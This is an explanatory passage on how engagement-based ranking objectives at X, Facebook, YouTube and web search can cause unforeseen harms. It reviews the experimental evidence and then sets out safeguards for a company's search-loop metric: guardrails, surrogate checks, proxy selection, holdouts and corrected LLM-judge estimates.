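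In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Switching feeds in either direction had no measurable effect on affective polarisation. But among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved to the right on current issues. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

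Switching the ranker off had no comparable effect, apparently because of whom people followed. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and people who switched to it began to follow conservative activists. People who left the ranked feed kept following the accounts they already followed, so they still saw posts from many of the same accounts. But the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may differ from other users in ways that make them easier to persuade.

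This experiment shows that X's ranker as a whole changed some opinions, but not that the engagement objective was responsible. The feed's conservative tilt could also come from other choices by the company, and Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects depend on the owner's preferences. A shift in opinion also isn't necessarily harmful, though probably few of these users turned on the feed to change their views on Ukraine.

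*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a still larger experiment, which replaced the ranking objective for 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 election. Five alternative rankers moved up or added posts that might reduce hostility, such as posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable, or news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

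Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, including a fall of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's feelings about the two parties. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, and they reported somewhat worse experiences. Stray and colleagues had planned to test ten outcomes. If none of the effects were real and the outcomes were independent, at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold in about 40% of such studies, so the small fall in polarisation needs to be replicated. Three outcomes passed, which is much less likely to happen by chance alone.

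### What the 2020 experiments could miss

The best-known evidence against the claim that feeds cause harm comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta, Facebook's owner, around the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw noticeably different political content, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not measurably change. Other experiments in the project, which removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, didn't change attitudes either.

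These large randomised experiments on real feeds are strong evidence against the idea that three months of Facebook's ranking makes people much more hostile than three months of a chronological feed. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of ranking. One reason, which the X experiment illustrates, is that most of these people had used the ranked feed for years, and when it was removed they kept whatever they had learned and the accounts they had followed.

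Another reason is that the experiments changed what some users saw but not what anyone posted. Suppose, as the Polish team estimated, that a party's posts went from 50% negative before a ranking change to 80% negative afterwards. If the ranked feed is now 85% negative, a user who switches to a chronological feed still sees 80%. The experiment measures a difference of five points, although the ranked feed has become 35 points more negative since the change. Every experiment on individual users has this weakness, including those on X.

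Whether a test finds harm also depends on which outcomes it measures. Affective polarisation builds up over many years, and a person's party rarely changes in a few weeks. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers on the X experiment works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities. The experiment would have found no effect if it had measured only polarisation and party.

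The comparison group can also change during an experiment. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the 2020 election. The ordinary ranked feed therefore contained less misinformation than usual while researchers were comparing it with the chronological feed.

A null result is still not evidence of harm. A claim that a harmful effect is too slow for an experiment to detect is worth little without some way to measure the effect. Lerman, for example, argues that polarisation and poor mental health among teenagers both come from tuning systems towards fast, predictable reactions. Her account plausibly connects several findings, but the studies she draws on don't test it as a whole, and she notes that researchers still dispute whether social media harms mental health at all.

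### YouTube and the rabbit hole

YouTube used to favour videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to watch time. Covington, Adams and Sargin, three Google engineers, described a later version in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). Their model learns to predict a click, but in training each click counts in proportion to the seconds watched, while each time a viewer ignores a video counts once. For a video that YouTube shows N times and viewers click k times, the model therefore learns odds of

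odds = (total seconds watched) / (N − k)

Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. The first has a misleading thumbnail and gets 50 clicks, but viewers leave after 30 seconds. The second gets 20 clicks, and viewers stay for 300 seconds. The odds, calculated here as total seconds watched divided by the number of showings without a click, are 1,500/950 ≈ 1.6 for the first video and 6,000/980 ≈ 6.1 for the second. These are close to the average seconds watched per showing, 1.5 and 6.0, so the second video ranks higher even though the first gets more than twice as many clicks.

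Critics, including the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci in 2018, soon argued that the new objective had a worse side effect. They said that if extreme videos hold people's attention, the recommender will suggest more and more of them and lead viewers down a "rabbit hole". Ribeiro and colleagues then traced millions of comments and found that many people who had commented on milder channels later commented on far-right ones. Chee and colleagues cite studies that report such pathways as a reason for their own work on harm. But the comments don't show that the recommender caused this shift, because people might have moved to those channels without any recommendations.

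Later studies tried to separate the algorithm's effect from that of viewers' choices. Milli and colleagues note that these studies found people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. A small group watched most of the extremist channel content, and its members tended to score high on racial and gender resentment before the tracking began. People who didn't subscribe to these channels rarely saw recommendations for them.

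Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used "counterfactual bots." Several automated accounts first watched the same videos in the same order as a real person had, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then kept watching what the person watched, while the others chose from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real viewers did. The difference was largest for the most partisan viewers, which suggests that their own choices did more than the recommender to keep them watching partisan videos.

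This is strong evidence that the recommender doesn't push passive viewers towards extremes, but weaker evidence about viewers who choose what to watch. The bots show what YouTube would offer if the person made no choices, but whether YouTube is to blame depends on what the person would have watched without a recommender. Suppose one recommendation in 20 is extreme and a certain viewer always clicks on it. A bot that picks at random would watch an extreme video only 5% of the time, which makes the recommender look harmless, but this viewer might never have found those videos without the recommender.

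Haroon and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 automated accounts to look partisan. The recommendations didn't become meaningfully more extreme as the accounts kept watching. But a growing share came from channels the researchers classed as problematic, such as conspiracy channels, especially for accounts on the far right. That share never exceeded 2.5%, though more than a third of the accounts came across at least one such recommendation.

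Little of this research measured what people believed afterwards. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) did, in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a custom-built video site. They offered people balanced or slanted recommendations and found only limited effects on their policy views. The experiments were short, so the doubts about the 2020 studies also apply to them.

The two sides may also be describing different periods. YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, and the studies that found the recommender was not to blame mostly used later data. Nobody ran these experiments on the version of YouTube that Tufekci criticised, which no longer exists. It is also hard to separate the algorithm's effects fully from users' choices, because people subscribe to channels they discovered through recommendations, just as X users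 followed activists whom the ranked feed had shown them.

### Why fewer women saw a careers advertisement

The clearest mechanism in these cases is an auction. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) studied a Facebook advertisement for careers in science and technology that ran in 191 countries. The advertiser wanted to reach men and women alike, but over 20% more men than women saw it. Women who saw the advertisement were more likely than men to click on it, so a lack of interest among women doesn't explain the gap.

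Facebook holds an auction each time it has space for an advertisement. In simplified form, the winner is the one with the highest value of

bid per click × predicted chance of a click

An invented example shows how equal bids can produce unequal audiences. Suppose the careers advertiser bids $5 per thousand views for both men and women. The highest rival bid for men is $3, $4 or $6, equally often. For women it is $3, $6 or $7, because shops also compete for female customers. The careers advertiser then wins two thirds of the auctions for men and one third for women. If it raises its bid to $6.50, it wins all the auctions for men and two thirds for women. Above $7, the gap disappears.

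Lambrecht and Tucker found that younger women were more expensive to reach, and concluded that a system that looks for cheap views will show such an advertisement to fewer of them. They also found that the gap did not follow women's position in each country's labour market. Their evidence on prices is observational, but experiments by Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) support it. In those experiments, spending more on an advertisement increased the share of women among the people who saw it.

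In the same experiments, Facebook showed advertisements for jobs in the timber industry to an audience that was 90% male and advertisements for supermarket cashiers to one that was 85% female, although both had the same target audience. Prices alone can't explain opposite results for two job advertisements, so Facebook's predictions of who would respond must also have played a part, and a company that corrected only for prices would still get unequal audiences.

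Women who never see an advertisement are unlikely to complain, because they don't know they have missed it. Lambrecht and Tucker measured who saw a careers advertisement on Facebook, but nobody knows how many careers it would have changed. The advertiser clearly hadn't foreseen that fewer women than men would see it, though we don't know whether anyone at Facebook had.

Discrimination in advertising can also have other causes. *Recommender Systems and Algorithmic Hate* (Smith, Jayne and Burke, 2022) mentions a case over housing advertisements that Facebook settled with the US Department of Justice in June 2022. The case concerned "Lookalike Audiences", a tool that finds people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. If most of those customers are white, the tool can exclude other people even when every view costs the same.

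### From a headache to a brain tumour

Researchers can measure a harm without proving its cause, as with searches about symptoms. In 2009, White and Horvitz, two researchers at Microsoft, used search logs and a survey of 515 people to study what they call cyberchondria. Someone searches for a common symptom, such as a headache, reads about rare and serious diseases that can cause it, and then searches for those. For some people, the worry continued after the search and interrupted other activities.

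Part of the explanation is that search results don't reflect how common a disease is. White and Horvitz found that pages linked headaches with brain tumours about as often as with caffeine withdrawal, although brain tumours are extremely rare. A ranker returns pages that match "headache", and people write a great deal about tumours. Suppose three of the first ten results discuss brain tumours but only one searcher in 10,000 has one. A searcher who treats the share of results as the probability of having a tumour would overestimate the risk by a factor of 3,000.

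This doesn't show that the ranker's objective caused the escalation. White and Horvitz found that escalation was associated with the amount of medical content people read, alarming words on the pages, and the searcher's tendency to fear the worst. Training on clicks could increase escalation, because frightening titles attract attention, but White and Horvitz didn't compare rankers with different objectives. To test this, a search engine would have to show comparable groups of searchers results from two rankers, one trained on clicks and the other on, say, doctors' judgements, and compare how often each group ends up reading about tumours.

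The company's loop rate would not detect this problem. Someone who goes from "headache" to "causes of headache" to "brain tumour survival" moves away from the first query, so the search looks like exploration rather than a loop.

### The answers side by side

| Alleged effect | Objective documented? | Effect measured? | Objective shown to cause it? | Unforeseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 2018 change spread outrage and false content | Yes, in public statements and leaked documents | Partly, mostly by Facebook itself | Partly: weakening one part of the formula reduced false content | Apparently at launch, but staff knew by late 2018 |
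| Twitter's ranking favoured angry, hostile tweets | Yes, engagement | Yes | Largely: a feed built from stated preferences was less angry | Unclear, but earlier research had linked hostility with engagement |
| X's ranked feed changed political views | Partly, since the owner's preferences may also matter | Yes for current issues; no change found in polarisation | No: the experiment tested the whole feed | Unclear |
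| YouTube's recommendations radicalised viewers | Yes, watch time | Yes for viewing, much less for beliefs | No for the period after 2019; unsettled before that | Unclear at first; critics had raised it by 2018 |
| Facebook showed a careers advertisement to fewer women | Yes, value in the auction | Yes for views, no for careers | Largely, through both prices and predicted responses | Yes for the advertiser; unclear for Facebook |
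| Web search turned minor symptoms into fears of rare diseases | Only in general terms | Yes | No | Probably at first |

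## Choosing safeguards and revising the target

About ten months after Facebook launched its 2018 ranking change, its researchers described what the change rewarded. In 2020 the company was still unwilling to accept a large drop in its metric to fix the problem. Safeguards are easier to agree on before people depend on a number. The company in the running example can still agree on them that early, though each safeguard has drawbacks and will miss some problems.

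### Guardrails before launch

*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes how Microsoft uses guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen. On Bing and the news site MSN, page load time is usually a guardrail. But almost every new feature slows a page slightly, so Microsoft tolerates small slowdowns and generally forbids large ones.

If a guardrail allows each release to slow the page by 0.5%, 20 releases can make it about 10% slower without any of them failing the check, so the guardrail also needs a yearly limit. Having too many guardrails makes false alarms likely. With 20 independent guardrails, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change has a 64% chance of setting off at least one.

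A guardrail is also useless if the test is too small. In one MSN experiment, page views per user rose by 0.5%, which was not statistically significant. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more, so the result did not show that page views were unchanged.

The company's most important guardrail is the share of tasks that succeed, and staff can calculate in advance how many tasks somebody has to check. Suppose the success rate is 90% under both versions. Staff want an 80% chance of passing the new version, but only a 5% chance of passing one whose success rate is lower by d. Each version then needs about

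n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / d²

checked tasks. That is about 450 if d is 5 percentage points and 2,800 if d is 2 points. At three minutes per task, checking both versions takes about 45 hours in the first case and 280 in the second.

### The surrogate paradox

Relying on a proxy to save those hours is risky, even if the proxy predicts success. Medical researchers call such a proxy a surrogate, and they have learned to be careful with it. People with ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of irregular heartbeat, die of heart problems more often, and regulators approved a drug because it reduced the arrhythmias. Later trials linked the drug to a significantly higher risk of cardiac death. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this case to explain the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that predicts the outcome but makes the outcome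 itself worse.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives conditions, from work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule the paradox out. Applied to loops, they are roughly these:

- Within each version, tasks without a loop succeed at least as often as tasks with one.
- The new version has no more loops than the old one.
- The new version succeeds at least as often as the old one among tasks with a loop, and also among tasks without one.

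In the example of 1,000 tasks, the plausible wrong answer lowers the loop rate, and tasks without a loop still succeed more often (82%) than tasks with one (53%). But success fell in both groups, from 100% and 67% under the old system, which breaks the last condition. Staff can check that condition only by measuring success under the new version, which the proxy was supposed to make unnecessary.

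Before they have any data, staff can at least ask three questions from Tyler VanderWeele that *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* recommends for judging surrogates. Might the change harm the outcome without going through the proxy? Might something else explain why the proxy and the outcome go together? Might the change move the proxy for one group of people when the proxy matters for another?

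The loop rate does badly on all three. A confident answer can mislead people directly. Hard questions cause both loops and failures. A change could reduce loops for people who would have succeeded anyway without helping those who fail. A good average can also hide harm to some people. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work by Ma and colleagues that bounds how many people this could affect.

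People who run experiments for a living seem less worried. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought that an effect rarely changes direction between a short test and the long run, and that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make interesting papers. In a Netflix study of 200 tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time.

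This is a good reason to trust early readings of a metric the company cares about, but a much weaker reason to trust early readings of the loop rate, which measures something other than the outcome. The experts also said that reversals are more common after changes to quality or relevance signals, which a search team makes all the time. In one Bing experiment, Song and colleagues deliberately made the results less relevant. People put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

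### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

A company that has already run many tests can use them to find out which proxies deserve trust. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, did this with 307 A/B tests of a recommender system. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect in a test and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

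quality = r / √(1 + noise/spread)

Here r is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. The spread is the variance of the true effects on the proxy, and the noise is the variance that chance adds in a single test. The noise is inversely proportional to the number of users.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that r is 0.5 for the loop rate and 0.9 for success in a sample of checked tasks. In a small test, the noise is a quarter of the spread for the loop rate but eight times the spread for checked success, because people can check only a few tasks. A larger test has 16 times as many users and checked tasks.

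| Proxy | r | Quality in the small test | Quality in the larger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop rate | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Checked success | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

The loop rate is the better guide in the small test but clearly the worse one in the larger test. No proxy is best for every test, so staff should consider the size of the test when choosing one.

Estimating r takes care because the same users produce both measurements. If one group happens to contain keener users, it will score higher on almost everything. In a synthetic example by Tripuraneni and colleagues, the correlation is only 0.2 between the true effects but about 0.53 between the measured effects. They use a statistical model to separate the two correlations. Sigerson and colleagues describe a simpler method, which splits each test's users at random and compares the effect on the proxy in one half with the effect on the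 outcome in the other.

The best of the three metrics that Tripuraneni and colleagues started with had a quality of 0.26. A weighted mix of them, with weights that depended on the size of the test, reached 0.30. Under their assumptions, the proxy and the true long-term effect point in the same direction with probability

½ + arcsin(quality)/π

which is about 60% for the mix. That is not much better than a coin toss. The figure does include many tests with tiny effects, and a team that acts only on statistically significant results should be right more often.

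Sometimes a test measures the outcome too, but with a lot of noise. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) works out how to combine the two for a Netflix program in which clicks are the proxy and plays are the outcome. The best blend gives clicks a weight of 52% in tests with 5 million people per group, but gives plays about 90% in tests with 25 million. Clicks alone led to better decisions than plays alone at every group size in the data, so a precise proxy can be more useful than a noisy measure of the outcome.

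However, relying only on the proxy becomes riskier as tests get larger. Chou simulated changes that had no effect on the outcome, and more of them passed when the tests were larger. A very large test detects even a tiny real effect on the proxy, and about half of the changes that do nothing for the outcome will move the proxy upwards.

All of this assumes that the next change resembles the earlier ones. A workshop participant gave the example of a team that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then notifies everyone every seven days. Similarly, the company could learn little about its first answer box from a record of past ranking changes.

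In *When Proxy Metrics Break*, a post for Spotify's experimentation product, Schultzberg describes changes that raised a proxy by 20% while the long-term metric barely moved. He advises teams to build for the long-term outcome and use the proxy only to check their work. A bigger "like" button gets more likes without improving the music. This is good advice, but a team that adds the answer box purely to help people could still mislead them.

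### Reading the test

A new layout in the Windows Store increased views of one type of page by 10%. Dmitriev and colleagues explain that those pages were blank, so people kept trying to open them. They recommend investigating any surprising result, even a favorable one. Several of their other cases apply directly to the loop rate.

When MSN moved a block of links higher up its page, the block's click-through rate fell by 40% even though clicks rose by 74%, because the number of times people saw the block rose by 200%. The loop rate is also a ratio, so staff should report the numbers of loops and tasks alongside it.

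In another test, MSN added slides to a picture gallery and engagement seemed to drop because the site's bot filter had started to exclude some of the most active users for clicking so much. Similarly, a filter that treats anyone who sends the same query ten times as a bot would remove the worst loops of repeated queries from the company's data.

Dividing users into groups after the test has started can show an effect that isn't real. On Bing, a new ranking algorithm seemed to increase visits both among people who saw a certain kind of link and among people who didn't, but not overall. Suppose three people who see the link make 10, 8 and 6 visits, and two who don't make 4 and 2. The averages are 8 and 3. If the new version stops showing the link to the person with 6 visits, the averages become 9 and 4, though nobody's behaviour has changed. The company would make this mistake if it compared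 loop rates separately for people who saw the answer box and people who didn't.

Bing also repeats every test in which a key metric improves. One improvement had a p-value of 0.029, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that large about 3% of the time. It disappeared when Bing reran the test with twice the traffic.

### What the ranker learns during a test

An A/B test normally splits users, which causes a problem when the ranker learns from clicks. *Measuring Service-Level Learning Effects in Search Via Query-Randomized Experiments* (Musgrave, Han and Gupta, 2023) explains this problem using Amazon's product search. The ranker uses past behaviour, such as how often people who typed a query clicked on a given product. Both versions in a test usually share these records, because separate ones would be expensive and would leave each version with less data.

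Suppose the new ranker tries out unfamiliar products and finds a good one. People click on it, and because both rankers learn from the same click data, the old one starts to show it too. Both groups of users benefit, so the test shows no difference. Sharing data in this way makes most improvements to a ranker look smaller than they are.

Musgrave and colleagues therefore split queries instead of users. Everyone who types "headphones" gets one version and everyone who types "kettle" gets the other, so what the ranker learns about headphones mostly stays with one version. They tested a change that gave new products more exposure, both by splitting users and by splitting queries.

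| | Split by user | Split by query |
|---|---|---|
| All purchases | −0.02% (−0.21 to 0.17) | +0.66% (0.28 to 1.03) |
| Purchases of new products | +0.48% (−0.24 to 1.21) | +2.21% (0.23 to 4.19) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The intervals for all purchases don't overlap, so a team that had run only the usual test would probably have dropped a useful change.

Splitting by query has drawbacks. A few queries account for much of the traffic, so chance affects the results more, and Musgrave and colleagues had to correct for how each query had performed before the test. The design also misses effects on a person's later searches, because that person sees both versions. This is a serious gap for the company, since people give up or stop trusting the search engine over the course of many searches. If staff split queries by exact wording, a person who rewords a query may also switch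 versions in the middle of a loop, so staff should first group near-identical queries and assign each group as a whole.

### Holdouts after launch

A holdout is a randomly chosen group that keeps the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one. It helps measure effects that develop slowly, such as people learning to ignore advertisements.

In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how the ads people see on Google affect their later clicks. People who keep seeing poor ads become less likely to click on any ad. Comparing a group that sees many ads with one that sees few can't isolate this learning, because the two groups are also looking at different pages. So the researchers showed two groups different ads for a while, then showed both the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned.

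That design gives an answer only after the treatment ends, when people may already be unlearning. In another design, one group saw the changed ads throughout, and a second group, made up of different people each day, saw them only on that day. Both groups saw the same kind of page on any given day, but only the first had had time to learn from it. The researchers identified people by browser cookies, which people sometimes delete, so they probably underestimated the learning.

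They found that people's willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had seen and clicked on before. Google then gave quality more weight in its ad auction and halved the number of ads in its mobile search results. An ordinary short test would have measured the lost clicks but missed most of the later benefit.

Short tests can be misleading about ranking too. Participants in the industry workshop said that a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half of its final effect on daily users. If the effect follows an exponential curve, as it roughly did in Google's ad experiments, the share visible after t months is

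1 − 2^(−t)

This is about 28% after two weeks, 88% after three months and 98% after six. A loss that will eventually matter may therefore be too small to notice when staff decide whether to launch.

The effect of a ranking change sometimes reverses over time. Facebook removed several quality signals from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of users who still had the old ranking.

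Holdouts require engineers to maintain the old version and leave some users without improvements. Schultzberg says that Spotify often keeps 10% of users on the old version for several weeks, which limits both burdens but is short compared with these examples. A year-long holdout usually measures the combined effect of many releases, so it can't show which one caused harm. It also misses changes that reach everyone, such as publishers rewriting their pages to suit the new ranker.

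### Surveys and quality ratings

The safeguards described so far limit the harm from a flawed proxy. A company can also look for signals with different flaws. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports the experience of seven large platforms, collected at an earlier workshop. To get such signals, platforms ask users whether a post was worth their time, pay people to rate quality, and let users ask for less of something. Participants generally believed that many quality measures increase user retention, even when they reduce clicks at first.

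A signal can suit one stage of tuning and not another. Few people answer surveys, so a ranker has to use a model's predictions of their answers. One platform at the same workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. In a launch test, staff can instead average thousands of real answers from each group.

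Quality ratings cover more items and don't depend on who responds. But an item's score is the same for every viewer, so an excellent page about German employment law gets a high rating even for an employee in France.

Meta has recently used a survey in live ranking. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, asked people how likely they were to return to the platform to view more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. The answers were better than engagement or two other surveys at predicting whether people came back the next day. A model that predicts the answers now adjusts the last stage of ranking, and in a 14-day A/B test it improved engagement, retention and content quality.

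The survey question is a good way to predict return visits, but people also return to things they wish they used less. Two weeks is too short to show whether the gains last. The platform also uses a person's stated intention to return as a proxy for their benefit, and then replaces that intention with a prediction of it.

Every new signal will develop the same problem, since rewarding a ranker or a team for survey scores encourages whatever raises those scores. This doesn't justify going back to clicks alone. Schultzberg recommends using several proxies that are different enough that it is hard to inflate one without harming another. That works only if the proxies fail in different situations. A convincing wrong answer would count as a success if the company measured only loops, clicks on the answer and satisfaction, because all three would improve. The company needs at least one measure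 that depends on whether the answer is right, and it should keep that measure out of training.

### Language models as judges

Checking answers by hand is slow, so many search teams now have a language model do it. In *Large Language Models Can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) collected careful feedback from real searchers, then chose a model and instructions that produced labels agreeing with it. These labels were as accurate as human labellers', but just paraphrasing the instructions changed their accuracy unpredictably.

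Publishers may also be able to fool such a judge. Alaofi and colleagues (2024) found that inserting a query's words into an irrelevant passage could lead models to label it relevant. Clarke and Dietz (2024) object that the method becomes circular if a ranker uses the same kind of model as the judge, because a high score may only mean that the two agree. LinkedIn's judge both supplies training labels and grades new versions, so a consistent error could pass through both stages. LinkedIn's A/B tests provide a separate check, though they measure behaviour rather than correctness.

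A judge can be accurate on average and still miss the failures the company most needs to detect. Suppose it accepts 95% of successful tasks, 80% of failed tasks in which someone believed a confident wrong answer, and 30% of other failed tasks. In the example of 1,000 tasks, it would put the success rate at 88.5% for the old system and 88.2% for the system that shows the wrong answer. The true rates are 90% and 78%, so the judge would show a drop of 0.3 percentage points instead of 12.

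Testing the judge on the old system wouldn't reveal this, since the old system had no answer box. People have to check a random sample from each version, and staff can then correct the judge's figure:

corrected success = judge's rate on all tasks + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) in the sample

If people's acceptance rate for the new version's tasks is 10.2 percentage points lower than the judge's, the estimate falls from 88.2% to 78%. The model's judgments make the estimate more precise, and the human sample corrects their bias.

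### The loop target as finally written

The company keeps its earlier definition of a loop, at least three similar queries in quick succession, and revises the rest of its target:

"The target is a lower loop rate, measured on a fixed mix of tasks. A reduction counts only if the version passes every guardrail. If several versions pass, the team launches the one with the highest checked success, and uses the loop rate to choose only when the difference in success is too small to measure."

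The last sentence makes success the real target. The loop rate is still useful for finding weak spots and choosing between similar versions, but search agents get no reward for avoiding loops unless their answer is correct, as in the gated training rewards described earlier.

The company assigns employees at random to the old or the new version and sets limits before the test starts. These limits are illustrative.

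| Guardrail | Limit | What it is meant to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Checked success, including one-query tasks | At most 1.7 points below the old version in 450 tasks each | Wrong answers, people giving up |
| Delay in the slowest 5% of searches | At most 50 milliseconds more per release and 150 per year | People who stop because searching is tedious |
| Share of assigned employees who search each month | At most 2% lower | People leaving |
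| Help-desk questions per assigned employee | At most 5% higher | Questions moving elsewhere |
| Agents' correct answers on invented facts | No measurable fall | Agents that stop early or guess |

The 1.7-point limit comes from the earlier calculation. With this limit and 450 tasks per version, a version that is really 5 points worse has only a 5% chance of passing.

People read all 900 sessions, 450 from each version, without knowing which version produced them, and compare each answer with the source document. Readers often can't tell from a log what someone needed, so the search page prompts a few randomly chosen employees to write down what they are looking for. This is more useful than asking whether they were satisfied, because someone who believes a wrong answer can still describe the need correctly. Searches about illness or dismissal are sensitive, so staff should remove names and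 let only a small group read them. These searches should still be included, because a wrong answer to one could do particular harm.

If the ranker learns from clicks, staff add a test that splits groups of similar queries. After launch, 10% of employees stay on the old version for a year. Each month, people check 450 new tasks from each version, which takes about 45 hours. After six months, they have checked 2,700 from each. If the success rate hasn't changed, that sample gives them an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of more than about 2 percentage points.

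The company withdraws the version if checked success is at least 1.6 points lower after six months, no matter how much the loop rate has improved. If success had not changed, chance would produce such a fall only about one time in 40. Before then, staff act only on a fall of at least 6 points in a single month, because if they reacted to every bad month, random variation would lead them to withdraw good versions.

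If two releases in a row reduce loops but fail the six-month check, the company withdraws the target as well, because the loop rate is probably rewarding the wrong changes. Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the decision should make it.
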